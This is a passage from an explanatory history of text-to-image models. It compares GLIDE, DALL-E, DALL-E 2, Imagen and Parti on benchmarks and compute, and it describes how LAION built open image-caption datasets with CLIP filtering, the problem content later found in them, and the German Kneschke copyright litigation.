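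People preferred images made at guidance scale 3, but FID was best at 1.5. FID penalises a lack of variety across 30,000 images, which people can't easily see when comparing two at a time. The lost variety can still matter. A small version of GLIDE tended to draw church-like buildings when asked for "a religious place", and guidance strengthened this tendency.

### GLIDE against DALL-E

GLIDE's zero-shot FID on MS-COCO was 12.24, compared with about 28 for DALL-E and 26.94 for LAFITE. It rose only to 12.89 when the researchers removed test photos that resembled images in the training data. Only two systems in the comparison scored better, XMC-GAN and a version of LAFITE, both GANs trained on MS-COCO itself.

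Nichol and colleagues also collected 1,000 judgements of realism and 1,000 of caption match for each comparison with DALL-E. They used two settings for DALL-E's temperature, which controls how often it picks less likely tokens. The table shows how often people preferred GLIDE to DALL-E at DALL-E's better setting, with ties counted as half a win.

| Version of the test | GLIDE more realistic | GLIDE the better match |
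|---|---|---|
| DALL-E without ranking by CLIP | 84% | 80% |
| DALL-E with ranking by CLIP | 87% | 69% |
| DALL-E with ranking, GLIDE's images passed through DALL-E's autoencoder | 66% | 61% |

GLIDE's images were not ranked in any of these tests. Ranking helped DALL-E's images match the caption but did not make them look more realistic. In the last row, GLIDE's images had the same loss of fine detail that DALL-E's autoencoder causes, and GLIDE's lead in realism shrank from 37 points above an even split to 16. Much of DALL-E's disadvantage in realism therefore came from compressing images into 1,024 tokens. People still preferred GLIDE, so the rest must have come from other differences.

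The paper states that GLIDE was trained on the same dataset as DALL-E and with "roughly equal" total training compute, though it gives no figure in FLOP. This is one of the cleanest comparisons of methods from the period, because neither more captions nor more compute can explain the improvement. DALL-E even had a data advantage when CLIP ranked its images, since CLIP had been trained on another 400 million pairs. The noise-trained CLIP made for GLIDE also had extra data, but the winning version of GLIDE didn't use it.

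GLIDE and DALL-E differed in more than the use of diffusion instead of tokens. GLIDE's two models had 5 billion parameters in total, against 12 billion in DALL-E's transformer. GLIDE's main model trained for 2.5 million updates of 2,048 pairs each, about 5.1 billion examples or 20 passes through the data, while DALL-E made fewer than two passes. Some of GLIDE's lead may therefore come from using the same compute to train a smaller network for longer.

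Guidance was another difference, and a large one. Nichol and colleagues trained a model with 300 million parameters on the same data and compared it with the one with 3.5 billion:

| Parameters | Guidance scale | Realism (Elo) | Match with the caption (Elo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 1 (none) | −131.8 | −136.4 |
| 300 million | 4 | 28.2 | 70.9 |
| 3.5 billion | 1 (none) | −23.9 | −27.1 |
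| 3.5 billion | 3 | 133.0 | 140.5 |

Guidance added 160 points to the small model's realism score, while making the network almost twelve times as large added 108. The small model with guidance beat the large one without it on both questions. The paper reports no vote between DALL-E and unguided GLIDE, so it doesn't show how GLIDE would have done on diffusion alone. The larger model was still better at giving each object the right colour and combining several objects in one scene.

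GLIDE could also edit pictures. After further training on images with parts erased, it filled a marked area according to a new description and matched the surrounding light and style. Nichol and colleagues built up a picture of a living room this way, adding a painting, a coffee table and a vase of flowers one at a time. GLIDE failed at some unusual requests, such as a cat with eight legs or a car with triangular wheels. It took 15 seconds to generate an image on an A100, the successor to the V100. This made it faster than DALL-E but far slower than a GAN.

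OpenAI kept the full model private because it feared that people would use it for disinformation. It released only a version with 300 million parameters, which Crowson and colleagues later compared with VQGAN-CLIP. For this version, OpenAI collected several hundred million other images and filtered out people, violent objects and some hate symbols. The released model was worse at unusual combinations, such as a hedgehog using a calculator, than a model of the same size trained on DALL-E's data. It even had trouble with an orange triangle, which no filter had targeted. Nichol and colleagues thought that the smaller dataset was the likely reason. However, the two datasets also differed in content, and the comparison was based on sample pictures rather than a vote.

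## How LAION built open datasets from Common Crawl

OpenAI never released the image-caption pairs it used to train CLIP, DALL-E and GLIDE. In 2021 a group of volunteers called LAION (Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network) set out to build a public replacement from Common Crawl. The group registered as a non-profit association in Germany. In August 2021 it released its first large dataset, LAION-400M, which was about as big as CLIP's training set. It released LAION-5B, with 5.85 billion pairs, in March 2022.

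OpenAI had chosen its image-caption pairs with a list of 500,000 search queries, and it released neither the list nor the pairs. LAION instead used CLIP, the model OpenAI had trained on those pairs, to decide which pairs from Common Crawl to keep. This method, called CLIP filtering, made the project cheap enough for volunteers, but it also made the open datasets depend on a model trained on closed data.

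### Volunteers and funders

Christoph Schuhmann and his colleagues credited the programmer Phil Wang with inspiring them. Wang had written DALLE-pytorch, a free version of DALL-E's code, but it was of little use without captioned images to train on. The volunteers organised their work on a chat server, and some ran the software on their own computers. Schuhmann, one of the founders, was a high-school teacher. Others worked at universities or at the Jülich research centre in Germany. Katherine Crowson, who had written the VQGAN-CLIP notebooks, co-wrote the LAION-5B paper.

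LAION's researchers mainly objected that work on models trained on image-caption pairs had moved into a few company laboratories. Researchers elsewhere could not repeat the experiments or check the training data.

*LAION-400M* (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021) named no funder for the first dataset. Hugging Face and Stability AI gave money and storage space for LAION-5B, and a firm called Doodlebot also contributed. Stability AI later used parts of LAION-5B to train Stable Diffusion, so it had helped pay for its own training data. Germany's publicly funded Gauss Centre for Supercomputing supported much of the testing by providing time on a supercomputer at Jülich.

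### From web pages to pairs

LAION-5B's software worked as follows:

1. It read Common Crawl's metadata files, which list the tags on each web page, and picked out every image tag with alt text.
2. A language detector sorted the texts into English, other languages and texts whose language it could not identify.
3. Rented computers collected batches of 10,000 image addresses from a central database and downloaded the images.
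4. The software dropped pairs with fewer than 5 characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data. It also dropped duplicates, oversized files and files that might be malicious.
5. CLIP computed an embedding for each image and each text. The software dropped English pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.28 and all other pairs below 0.26.
6. For the remaining pairs, it saved the image's address, the text, the image's size and the similarity, but not the image.

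The downloading needed very little hardware. LAION ran roughly 300 rented computers at once, each with two virtual processors, 1 gigabyte of memory and a connection of 10 megabits per second. Each computer handled 10,000 links in about 10 to 15 minutes. At that rate, 300 computers would take about 116 to 174 days to process 50 billion links.

LAION downloaded the images in the second half of 2021, according to *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), a translation of a court press release by the picture-industry association CEPIC. That period had 184 days, which is consistent with the estimate.

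The connection speed also indicates how small the images were. At 10 megabits per second, a computer can receive 750 megabytes in 10 minutes, so 10,000 links delivered at most 75 kilobytes each on average. At the slower pace, the limit is about 113 kilobytes. Typical web pictures are about this size, but a professional photograph at full resolution is many times larger.

| Stage | Image-caption pairs |
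|---|---|
| Candidates from Common Crawl | about 50 billion |
| LAION-5B | 5.85 billion |
| English part (LAION-2B-en) | 2.32 billion |
| Part in more than 100 other languages | 2.26 billion |
| Part without a clear language | 1.27 billion |
| LAION-High-Resolution, a subset | 170 million |
| LAION-Aesthetics, a subset | 120 million |

LAION kept about one in nine candidate pairs, but the English part of the dataset alone had more than five times as many pairs as CLIP's training set.

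Anyone who wants to train a model on LAION's data has to download the images again. LAION published a program for this, img2dataset, which could fetch 100 million images in 20 hours on one computer with a fast connection. At that rate, LAION-400M takes a little over three days and LAION-5B about seven weeks.

Common Crawl had been archiving pages since 2008, and a determined group could probably have carried out the first four steps years earlier. The new element in 2021 was CLIP, a free model that could estimate how well a text matched an image. CLIP may not have been essential. Google's ALIGN, trained on data that had passed through only simple filters, had reached 76.4 per cent on ImageNet, slightly more than the 75.4 per cent of the best model trained for the LAION-5B paper. The networks also differed, so it is unclear from these scores how much CLIP filtering helped.

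### Choosing a threshold

For LAION-400M, Schuhmann and colleagues looked at samples and set the cosine similarity threshold at 0.3. A score has to be compared with the scores of other pairs, because CLIP's training only pushes matching pairs above mismatched ones, not close to 1. A matching pair can therefore have a similarity of only 0.3, which means an angle of about 73 degrees between the image and caption embeddings.

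The organisers of DataComp, a later academic contest in filtering web data, collected 12.8 billion pairs from Common Crawl and scored them with the same version of CLIP as LAION. Only 30 per cent scored above 0.281, according to *Who's in and who's out?*. LAION-5B used almost the same threshold for English text but kept only about 12 per cent of its candidates overall. Differences in how the two groups cleaned and counted their candidates may explain part of the gap.

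LAION lowered its minimum CLIP similarity from 0.3 in 2021 to 0.28 in 2022, which admitted more doubtful pairs. For captions in languages other than English, it used another research group's multilingual version of CLIP, with a threshold of 0.26.

### Contents and subsets

Many of the images were too small for a high-resolution generator. Of the 413 million images in LAION-400M, about 211 million measured at least 256 pixels in both directions, the size of DALL-E's pictures, and only 67 million measured at least 512. The larger LAION-5B offered more images to choose from, and its LAION-High-Resolution subset collected 170 million for programs that enlarge pictures.

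LAION-Aesthetics contains 120 million images that a simple formula rated as attractive. The formula multiplies each number in an image's CLIP embedding by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The subset is only 2 per cent of LAION-5B, but it still has 36 times as many pairs as Google's Conceptual Captions.

Russian was the most common language in the non-English part, at 10.6 per cent, or about 240 million pairs. French, German, Spanish and Chinese each made up between 6 and 8 per cent. Most of the texts without a clear language seemed to be names of products and places.

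LAION also published the CLIP embeddings and a website for searching them. When Schuhmann and colleagues searched LAION-5B for an armchair that looks like an apple, the first result was a picture captioned "Green Apple Chair". OpenAI had made a similar request famous with DALL-E's avocado armchairs. DALL-E's training data remains private, but images similar to some of its odd combinations may already have been on the web.

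### Retraining CLIP on open data

To test the data, LAION's researchers trained new CLIP models on it and compared them with OpenAI's. They used the same architectures and training settings, so any difference in performance should come mostly from the data. They trained each model on 128 to 400 A100 processors.

The table shows zero-shot accuracy for two sizes of Vision Transformer. The smaller, ViT-B/32, cuts images into patches 32 pixels wide, while the larger, ViT-L/14, uses patches 14 pixels wide. ObjectNet consists of test photos that paid workers took in their own homes.

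| Model | Training data | ImageNet | Sketches | ObjectNet | Average of 35 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI, 400 million | 63.3% | 42.3% | 44.2% | 45.4% |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 62.9% | 49.4% | 43.9% | 45.6% |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B-en | 65.7% | 52.9% | 48.7% | 47.9% |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI, 400 million | 75.6% | 59.6% | 69.0% | 55.7% |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 72.8% | 59.6% | 59.9% | 51.8% |
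| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B-en | 75.2% | 63.3% | 65.5% | 54.6% |

The small network did as well on most tests when trained on LAION-400M as when trained on OpenAI's collection, and clearly better on sketches. The large network did worse with LAION-400M, by 2.8 points on ImageNet and 9.1 on ObjectNet. Training on nearly six times as many pairs closed most of the gap. OpenAI's selection was therefore better for the same number of pairs, at least for large networks.

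MetaCLIP's results are further evidence that the weak point of LAION-400M was probably how LAION selected pairs, rather than the raw material on the web. A mid-sized CLIP model trained on LAION-400M reached 67.0 per cent on ImageNet, slightly less than OpenAI's version. MetaCLIP beat OpenAI's version with the same number of pairs, also from Common Crawl.

Another test compared datasets while keeping the method and training compute fixed. Schuhmann and colleagues trained two ViT-L/14 models on 34 billion images each, counting repeats, which meant about 15 passes through LAION-2B-en or more than 80 through the smaller LAION-400M. The model trained on LAION-2B-en scored 75.4 per cent on ImageNet, only 1.5 points more than the 73.9 per cent scored by the model trained on LAION-400M.

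These tests measured how well models recognise images, and the early tests with generators were much weaker. For LAION-400M, the volunteers trained DALLE-pytorch for one pass over 7.2 million random pairs on a single consumer graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory. CLIP then picked the best 8 of 128 images for each caption. Schuhmann and colleagues called the results "sufficient quality" but reported no FID score and held no vote on image quality. For LAION-5B, they used their data to further train the small version of GLIDE that OpenAI had released, and published sample images beside the original's. Both experiments showed that the data could be used to train a generator. Evidence of good image quality came later, from much larger models including Google's Imagen and Stable Diffusion.

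### What CLIP filtering keeps and removes

LAION meant to free researchers from OpenAI's closed data, but it filtered its pairs with CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on that data. If an object rarely appeared in OpenAI's 400 million pairs, CLIP may fail to recognise it and give a good caption a low score, and LAION's filter then drops the pair from the open dataset too. Google's Conceptual Captions had a similar problem, because its image classifier could confirm only things it had been trained to recognise. With CLIP, nobody outside OpenAI could inspect the training data for gaps.

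Some of the errors go the other way. CLIP can read writing in pictures, and a caption that merely repeats the writing gets a high score. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *T-MARS*, examined 500 LAION pairs by hand:

| Relation between image and caption | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The picture matches, and it has no writing | 46.7% |
| The picture matches, and it has unrelated writing | 9.8% |
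| The picture and the writing both match | 19.1% |
| Only the writing matches | 20.7% |
| Nothing matches | 3.7% |

Only 3.7 per cent of the pairs were plain mismatches, often because a website had replaced a missing image. The filter therefore worked as LAION intended. But in another fifth of the pairs, including many book covers, only the writing in the image connected it with its caption. Given the sample of 500, the true share of such pairs is probably between 17 and 24 per cent.

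To remove such pairs, Maini and colleagues painted over the writing in each image with the surrounding colour, computed the CLIP similarity again and dropped the lower-scoring half. On 64 million LAION pairs, with a ResNet-50 and a fixed amount of training, this raised ImageNet accuracy from 26.3 to 32.5 per cent. Setting a stricter threshold on the ordinary CLIP scores, so that only the top half remained, lowered accuracy slightly, to 25.7 per cent. They tested only recognition, and a generator might still learn something from book covers, such as how to draw letters.

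Schuhmann and colleagues expected a larger CLIP model to filter better, but the larger versions were not yet public when they began, and they used the small one throughout for consistency. However, according to *Who's in and who's out?*, another group later found that a more accurate CLIP model doesn't always select better training data.

The filter also affects who appears in a dataset. *Who's in and who's out?*, a University of Washington study, compared DataComp's pairs before and after CLIP filtering, using software to guess which groups of people an image or text referred to. The filter removed pairs relating to LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates, and it favoured material about Western countries. Some of these groups were already scarce. The study didn't test LAION's data, but LAION used the same kind of filter on the same archive, so similar effects are likely.

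Images from stock photo agencies and British and American news sites passed the filter at much higher rates than average, because it favored captions that describe the picture, as theirs usually do. These businesses also make their living by selling or licensing pictures, so the filter tended to select images whose owners had the most reason to object.

### Offensive, private and illegal material

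Abeba Birhane, Vinay Uday Prabhu and Emmanuel Kahembwe published a critical study of LAION-400M in October 2021, two months after its release. Using LAION's own search tools, they found pornography, images of rape, and racist slurs and stereotypes in the dataset. They also constructed examples in which a misogynistic or racist description would pass the CLIP filter while a reasonable one would fail. A high CLIP similarity score does not guarantee a decent caption, because CLIP also learned its associations from the web.

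Schuhmann and colleagues responded by adding better labels to LAION-5B. They used one classifier to detect pornographic images, another to detect other kinds of harmful content, and a third program to estimate whether an image had a watermark. The first classifier flagged about 175 million images, or 3 per cent of the total. LAION's earlier software had flagged less than 1 per cent of LAION-400M, but the classifiers differed, so LAION-5B didn't necessarily contain a larger share of pornographic images.

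LAION left offensive but legal material in LAION-5B so that researchers could study it, and users could filter it out with the dataset's labels. LAION's researchers argued that critics could find such problems only because the dataset was public, whereas nobody outside OpenAI could search CLIP's training data. They recommended using LAION-5B only for academic research.

The argument for openness is good, but the warning had little effect. Companies used LAION's data for image generators with tens of millions of users. OpenAI had likewise declared any deployed use of CLIP out of scope, and filtering data with CLIP for commercial models is arguably such a use. In 2023, a second study by Birhane and others found hateful content in LAION-2B-en too. The dispute remains open in late 2026, since labels help only if the people who train a model use them.

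In September 2022 an artist also found photographs from private medical records in the dataset, and in 2023 journalists at the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk reported that it contained large amounts of other sensitive personal data. LAION can delete a link from the dataset, but the image stays on the original website.

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported the most serious finding about LAION-5B, which was that it contained 3,226 suspected links to child sexual abuse material. Outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them. Thiel relied partly on hashes, numerical fingerprints that let software recognise known illegal images without anyone looking at them. The suspected links made up about one in 1.8 million of the dataset's links. LAION had tried to remove illegal content during collection using CLIP embeddings, but this filter evidently missed some.

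LAION took LAION-5B and LAION-400M offline, citing its zero-tolerance policy on illegal content. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, which is still the replacement in late 2026. Cleaning the public list could not change the copies others had already downloaded or the models they had trained.

### The Hamburg copyright case

In April 2023 the German stock photographer Robert Kneschke found many of his photos in LAION's data and asked LAION to remove them. LAION replied that it "only maintains a database containing links" to public images, as quoted in PetaPixel's *Court Rules Against Photographer Who Sued AI Dataset for Copyright Theft* (2024). The finished dataset did contain only links, but LAION had to download each photo to check it against its text, and Kneschke sued over this copying.

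The case concerns one watermarked preview image that LAION downloaded from a photo agency's website in 2021. LAION said it deleted the file after the check, according to heise online's *Laion versus stock photographer*. The agency's website prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like".

Two exceptions in German copyright law are in dispute. Both cover text and data mining, which the law defines as the automated analysis of digital works to obtain information. Section 44b allows anyone to copy lawfully accessible works for this purpose unless the rights holder has objected. For works online, the objection must be machine-readable. Section 60d allows research organisations without commercial aims to make such copies for scientific research, even if the rights holder objects.

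The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's claim on 27 September 2024. It relied on the research exception and left open whether Section 44b applied. The city's appeal court, the Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, upheld the result on 10 December 2025. It explained in *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025) that both the research exception and Section 44b covered the download. The agency's prohibition counted as Kneschke's own, but it did not meet the required form because it was an ordinary sentence. The court also treated building the dataset as applied research, even though companies could use the dataset, because no company had a decisive influence on LAION.

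Associations of artists and photographers criticised the ruling. photoscala's *OLG-Urteil im Fall LAION* (2026) reported that one of them, AG Bildkunst, saw it as a guide to getting around copyright and called for changes to the European directive behind the German law. photoscala also wrote that the judges had counted later use by AI companies as applied research, but in its press release the court applied that term to the creation of the dataset, adding only that possible commercial use doesn't change this.

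The machine-readability requirement may matter more for future collections. According to CEPIC, the appeal court found that Kneschke had not shown that software in the second half of 2021 could read a prohibition written in ordinary language. The court did not decide what rights holders must do now. Software has become much better at understanding written text since then, so a court might decide differently about a download made today.

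The appeal court allowed Kneschke to take the case to the Federal Court of Justice, which heard it on 3 September 2026. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a reproduction, so the remaining question was whether an exception justified it. According to the AFP report *Datensatz für KI-Training* in Unternehmen-Heute, Kneschke's lawyer said that LAION had not done data mining, because mining means analysing large amounts of data and the software had compared only one image with one text at a time. LAION's lawyer called the check a textbook example of data mining, because it produced the information that a text and an image matched. Kneschke's objection seems weak, since the legal definition covers the analysis of "one or more" works.

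Koch also said that the court would have to refer open questions about the European directive to the European Court of Justice, which could delay a final ruling for a long time. The Federal Court had not ruled by late November 2026, when Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gave 17 December as the date of its decision. The case is only about copying images to build the dataset. Other lawsuits have raised the separate question of whether a company may train a generator on them.

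## DALL-E 2, Imagen and Parti in spring 2022

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 in April 2022, and two teams at Google followed with Imagen in May and Parti in June. All three could produce images 1,024 pixels wide, four times the width of GLIDE's. DALL-E 2 uses a CLIP embedding as an intermediate step between caption and picture. Imagen processes the caption with a language model trained on text alone. Parti predicts image tokens one at a time, as DALL-E did, instead of using diffusion.

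### DALL-E 2

CLIP's image encoder turns a picture into an embedding. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, trained a diffusion model to do the reverse, and therefore called their method unCLIP. DALL-E 2 draws a picture as follows:

1. CLIP's text encoder computes an embedding of the caption.
2. A network called the prior uses the caption and this embedding to produce a CLIP image embedding, such as a fitting picture might have.
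3. A diffusion model called the decoder draws an image of 64 by 64 pixels from the image embedding.
4. Two more diffusion models enlarge the image, first to 256 and then to 1,024 pixels.

The prior is also a diffusion model, but it removes noise from an embedding instead of from pixels. In training, it receives a noisy version of a real image's embedding z, together with the caption, and predicts the clean version:

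Loss = average of |predicted z − z|²

The prior is useful because the embeddings of a caption and a matching image are usually far apart, and because many different pictures fit the same caption. In a test with small models, feeding the caption's embedding straight into the decoder gave an FID of 16.55, while using the prior gave 7.99. A decoder trained on caption embeddings from the start scored 9.16. People had a modest preference for the images made with the prior over those from this second decoder, choosing them 57 per cent of the time for realism and 53 per cent for the match with the caption.

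OpenAI's main comparison was with its own earlier programs. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2*, evaluators preferred DALL-E 2 to DALL-E 88.8 per cent of the time for realism and 71.7 per cent for the match with the caption. GLIDE had beaten DALL-E by almost the same margins, 87 and 69 per cent, when CLIP ranked DALL-E's images. DALL-E 2 was therefore probably not far ahead of GLIDE, and a direct vote confirmed this:

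| Question | Share preferring DALL-E 2 to GLIDE |
|---|---|
| Which image is more realistic? | 48.9% |
| Which image matches the caption better? | 45.3% |
| Which set of 16 images is more varied? | 70.5% |

The margin of error is about 3 points, so the two programs tied on realism and GLIDE was slightly better at following captions. DALL-E 2 produced more varied pictures. As the guidance scale rises, GLIDE's pictures of a vase of roses converge on the same camera angle, colour and size. In DALL-E 2, the prior has already fixed the content of each picture, so stronger guidance of the decoder improves the light and shadows without making the pictures more alike. Variety improves FID scores, which helps explain why DALL-E 2's score on MS-COCO (10.39) was better than GLIDE's (12.24).

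These gains came mostly from the method. The decoder has the same design as GLIDE's main model, and OpenAI trained all the drawing components on the 250 million pairs it had collected for DALL-E. The decoder processed 1.6 billion examples, counting repeats, compared with 5.1 billion for GLIDE. However, DALL-E 2 also relied on a new CLIP model trained on about 650 million images. When Ramesh and colleagues added CLIP's noisier pairs to the training data for the drawing components, the generated images got worse in early tests.

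The public used a different version of DALL-E 2, which OpenAI had trained for longer on a larger dataset filtered for safety and attractiveness.

### Imagen

In *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) replaced CLIP with T5-XXL, a language model that Google had trained on about 800 gigabytes of web text without any images. They used only its encoder and kept the encoder's 4.6 billion parameters fixed. They could therefore embed each caption once and store the result, so the encoder added hardly any computation to the image model's training.

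A 2-billion-parameter diffusion model then generates a 64-by-64-pixel image, using attention over the embeddings of all the caption's tokens. Two smaller diffusion models enlarge the image, first to 256 by 256 pixels and then to 1,024 by 1,024. In training, the researchers added varying amounts of noise to the small images and gave the enlarging models the noise level as an input, so these models learned to correct flaws in the small image instead of copying them.

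Imagen also uses stronger guidance than earlier systems. Strong guidance improves the match with the caption, but it can push the estimated colour values beyond the permitted range of −1 to 1, which produces garish or even blank images. Cutting off values outside this range prevents blank images but loses detail. Saharia and colleagues instead chose a limit s at each step so that nearly all values, for example 99.5 per cent, lay between −s and s. If s was greater than 1, they cut values off at −s and s, then divided them all by s. With s = 1.5, the values 0.6, 1.2 and 1.5 become 0.4, 0.8 and 1. Cutting them off at 1 would give 0.6, 1 and 1, making the two brightest values the same.

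Imagen achieved a zero-shot FID of 7.27 on MS-COCO, better than DALL-E 2 or the GANs trained on MS-COCO. Raters who compared its images with the real photographs found Imagen's more realistic about 39 per cent of the time, or 44 per cent for captions that didn't mention people. They judged that both matched the captions about equally well.

Google trained Imagen on about 460 million image-caption pairs from its internal collections and about 400 million from LAION-400M. It did not release the model, partly because critics had found pornography and racist slurs in LAION-400M. Google's researchers had also noticed that Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin and to follow Western gender stereotypes about professions.

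### Language models trained on text alone

Saharia and colleagues compared the effects of enlarging Imagen's text encoder and its diffusion model. They paired a 300-million-parameter diffusion model with T5 encoders of several sizes, and found that larger encoders improved both the FID and how well images matched their captions, as scored by CLIP. Enlarging the diffusion model from 300 million to 2 billion parameters also helped, but less.

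The Imagen team trained two diffusion models of a billion parameters each, one with T5-XXL and one with the text encoder of a public CLIP model. To compare the models, the team compiled DrawBench, a list of 200 prompts in 11 categories that include colours, counting, positions, rare words and writing in the image. Raters preferred the images made with T5 in all 11 categories. On the simpler captions of MS-COCO, the two models scored about the same.

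T5-XXL is also much larger than CLIP's text encoder, so this comparison doesn't show that text is better training data than captions. On MS-COCO, T5-XXL only tied with CLIP, and the smaller versions of T5 did worse. So for everyday scenes, training on captions seems to have been the more efficient way to produce a text encoder. T5-XXL did better than CLIP on complicated sentences, which are common in books and articles but rare in alt text.

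T5 was itself an existing resource, which Google had trained for other purposes at least two years before Imagen. Because T5 was trained only on text, Imagen's diffusion models still had to learn what things such as corgis look like from 860 million image-caption pairs.

Raters also compared the finished Imagen with other systems on DrawBench. They clearly preferred it to DALL-E 2 in 7 of the 11 categories for how well the images matched the prompt, and in all 11 for image quality. Against GLIDE, the corresponding counts were 8 and 10. Google chose the prompts itself, though it took some from the DALL-E paper, critics of DALL-E 2 and Reddit users. Some of the prompts were difficult for Imagen too. Google did not rank Imagen's images to select the best ones before the vote.

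### Parti

*Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduced Parti, which treats image generation as a kind of translation from a caption to image tokens. A transformer encoder processes the caption, and a much larger transformer decoder predicts the image tokens. The largest version has 20 billion parameters. Like DALL-E, Parti represents an image by 1,024 tokens, but it uses a newer autoencoder that reconstructs images more accurately. A small additional network enlarges the resulting image.

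Parti also applies classifier-free guidance, a technique developed for diffusion models, to its next-token scores. Yu and colleagues found that this clearly improved how well the images matched their captions, especially for difficult prompts. For each prompt, they generated 16 images and kept the one that CoCa, a Google model similar to CLIP, ranked highest.

Parti's training data included LAION-400M and about 400 million pairs selected from ALIGN's collection. The rest came from JFT-4B, a Google collection of roughly 4 billion images with labels instead of captions. For these images, training switched at random between the labels and captions written by another model. Parti thus had about as many captioned web images as Imagen, plus several times as many images with labels or synthetic captions.

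| | DALL-E 2 | Imagen | Parti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | CLIP's, plus GLIDE's | T5-XXL, fixed | trained with the image decoder |
| Method | diffusion | diffusion | autoregressive |
| Parameters, main image model | 3.5 billion | 2 billion | 20 billion |
| Images in its training data | 250 million | 860 million | over 4 billion |
| Examples processed, with repeats | 1.6 billion | 5.1 billion | 3.7 billion |
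| Zero-shot FID, MS-COCO | 10.39 | 7.27 | 7.23 |

Parti's results cast some doubt on how much a text-only language model was needed. Yu and colleagues pretrained the text encoder on web text and on matching captions to images. In a 3-billion-parameter version, this pretraining lowered the loss only marginally. Training on image generation then made the encoder worse at ordinary language tests. Parti still matched Imagen's FID and could often spell short phrases correctly on signs.

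The researchers also compared Parti with a simple search program that returned the training image that best fitted the caption. On MS-COCO captions, people found Parti's image more realistic than the retrieved one 45.2 per cent of the time, and a better match to the caption 55.2 per cent of the time. These captions describe everyday scenes, for which the training images usually already included a suitable picture. Parti did better on PartiPrompts, a list of about 1,600 more varied and often fanciful prompts, where people preferred its image 63.2 per cent of the time for realism and 75.9 per cent for the match.

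### Whether diffusion was necessary

Imagen and Parti have nearly equal FIDs, and Parti is autoregressive, so diffusion was not necessary for a good score. Make-A-Scene, another autoregressive system from the same spring, had already reached 11.84, slightly better than GLIDE. But Imagen and Parti can be compared only on FID, since neither team asked people to compare them.

Parti needed a lot of compute. It trained for 450,000 updates of 8,192 images each, or about 3.8 trillion image tokens. By the rule of thumb used for DALL-E, this comes to

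6 × 20 billion × 3.8 trillion ≈ 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP

or about eleven times DALL-E's total. The true figure is probably a little lower, because the part of the network that encodes the caption doesn't process image tokens.

The rule doesn't work for Imagen, because a U-Net applies the same parameters at many places in an image. Imagen's compute can instead be estimated from GLIDE's, since Imagen's main diffusion model was nearly as large and trained for the same number of updates with the same batch size. GLIDE used roughly as much training compute as DALL-E, about 4 × 10²² FLOP. Even with a generous allowance for the two models that enlarge its images, Imagen probably used no more than a quarter of Parti's compute, excluding the training of T5.

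This makes diffusion look much cheaper, but most of Parti's compute bought only a small improvement in FID:

| Parameters | Approximate training compute (FLOP) | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 0.8 × 10²² | 14.10 |
| 750 million | 1.7 × 10²² | 10.71 |
| 3 billion | 6.8 × 10²² | 8.10 |
| 20 billion | 45 × 10²² | 7.23 |

The compute figures assume that all four versions trained for the same number of updates. If so, the version with 3 billion parameters came within a point of Imagen with similar compute, though it used more images and CoCa's ranking. Increasing the size to 20 billion parameters mattered more for difficult prompts. On PartiPrompts, people judged the larger version the better match to the prompt 62.7 per cent of the time, and its lead was especially clear when the image had to contain writing.

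Parti's smallest version had about a thirty-fourth of DALL-E's parameters and a fifth of its training compute, yet its FID was about half of DALL-E's 27.5. Both models predict the same number of image tokens from a vocabulary of the same size, and both generate several candidate images and rank them. The improvement must therefore have come from other changes, such as guidance, the better autoencoder, the separate text encoder and the larger dataset. Guidance may also explain some of GLIDE's lead over DALL-E, which looked like an advantage of diffusion in 2021.

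### Attributes and relations

In April 2022, Marcus, Davis and Aaronson tested whether DALL-E 2 could follow complicated sentences. For *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2* (2022), they wrote fourteen deliberately difficult prompts and generated ten images for each. Five prompts produced at least one entirely correct image, but no prompt produced ten.

They called the visual quality "stunning". If a prompt named two or three objects, DALL-E 2 almost always drew them, but it often gave a feature to the wrong object or put the objects in the wrong places. When they asked for a pear cut into seven pieces and arranged in a ring, one image in ten had seven pieces. When they asked for an old man talking to his parents, no image showed two people older than he was. When they asked for an oil painting of a couple caught in the rain without umbrellas, half the images showed the couple with an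 umbrella.

Marcus and colleagues pointed out that whether this counts as failure depends on the use. An illustrator can pick the best of ten images, while a safety-critical system has to be right every time. Their sample was small, and they chose prompts they expected to be hard. *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double* (2022) found that DALL-E 2 broke basic rules about which word refers to which thing, but it also used a small set of prompts written to expose the problem.

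OpenAI itself had found that DALL-E 2 was worse than GLIDE at drawing "a red cube on top of a blue cube". Ramesh and colleagues suspected that CLIP's embedding doesn't record which colour belongs to which object. When they encoded a picture of such objects with CLIP and reconstructed it with the decoder, the decoder often swapped the colours.

CLIP's training probably explains this. A model can usually pick the right caption out of 32,768 just by detecting red, blue and cubes, because the batch is unlikely to contain a second caption with the colours reversed. Marcus and colleagues also cite Winoground, a test of matching images with captions that differ only in word order, on which CLIP did no better than chance.

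The problem was therefore partly specific to DALL-E 2. Imagen's lead over it was especially large for colours, positions and writing. But no system handled relations reliably. Imagen and DALL-E 2 both had trouble drawing a horse riding an astronaut, and Parti usually put the astronaut on the horse. Yu and colleagues reported that Parti could count up to about seven objects of one kind, but placed things left or right more or less at random. When they asked for a plate without bananas, it tended to draw bananas. They noted that WordsEye, a 2001 program that arranged ready-made 3D objects by fixed rules, could handle numbers, positions and negation precisely. But it could draw far fewer things, and its pictures were much cruder.

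### Scott Alexander's bet

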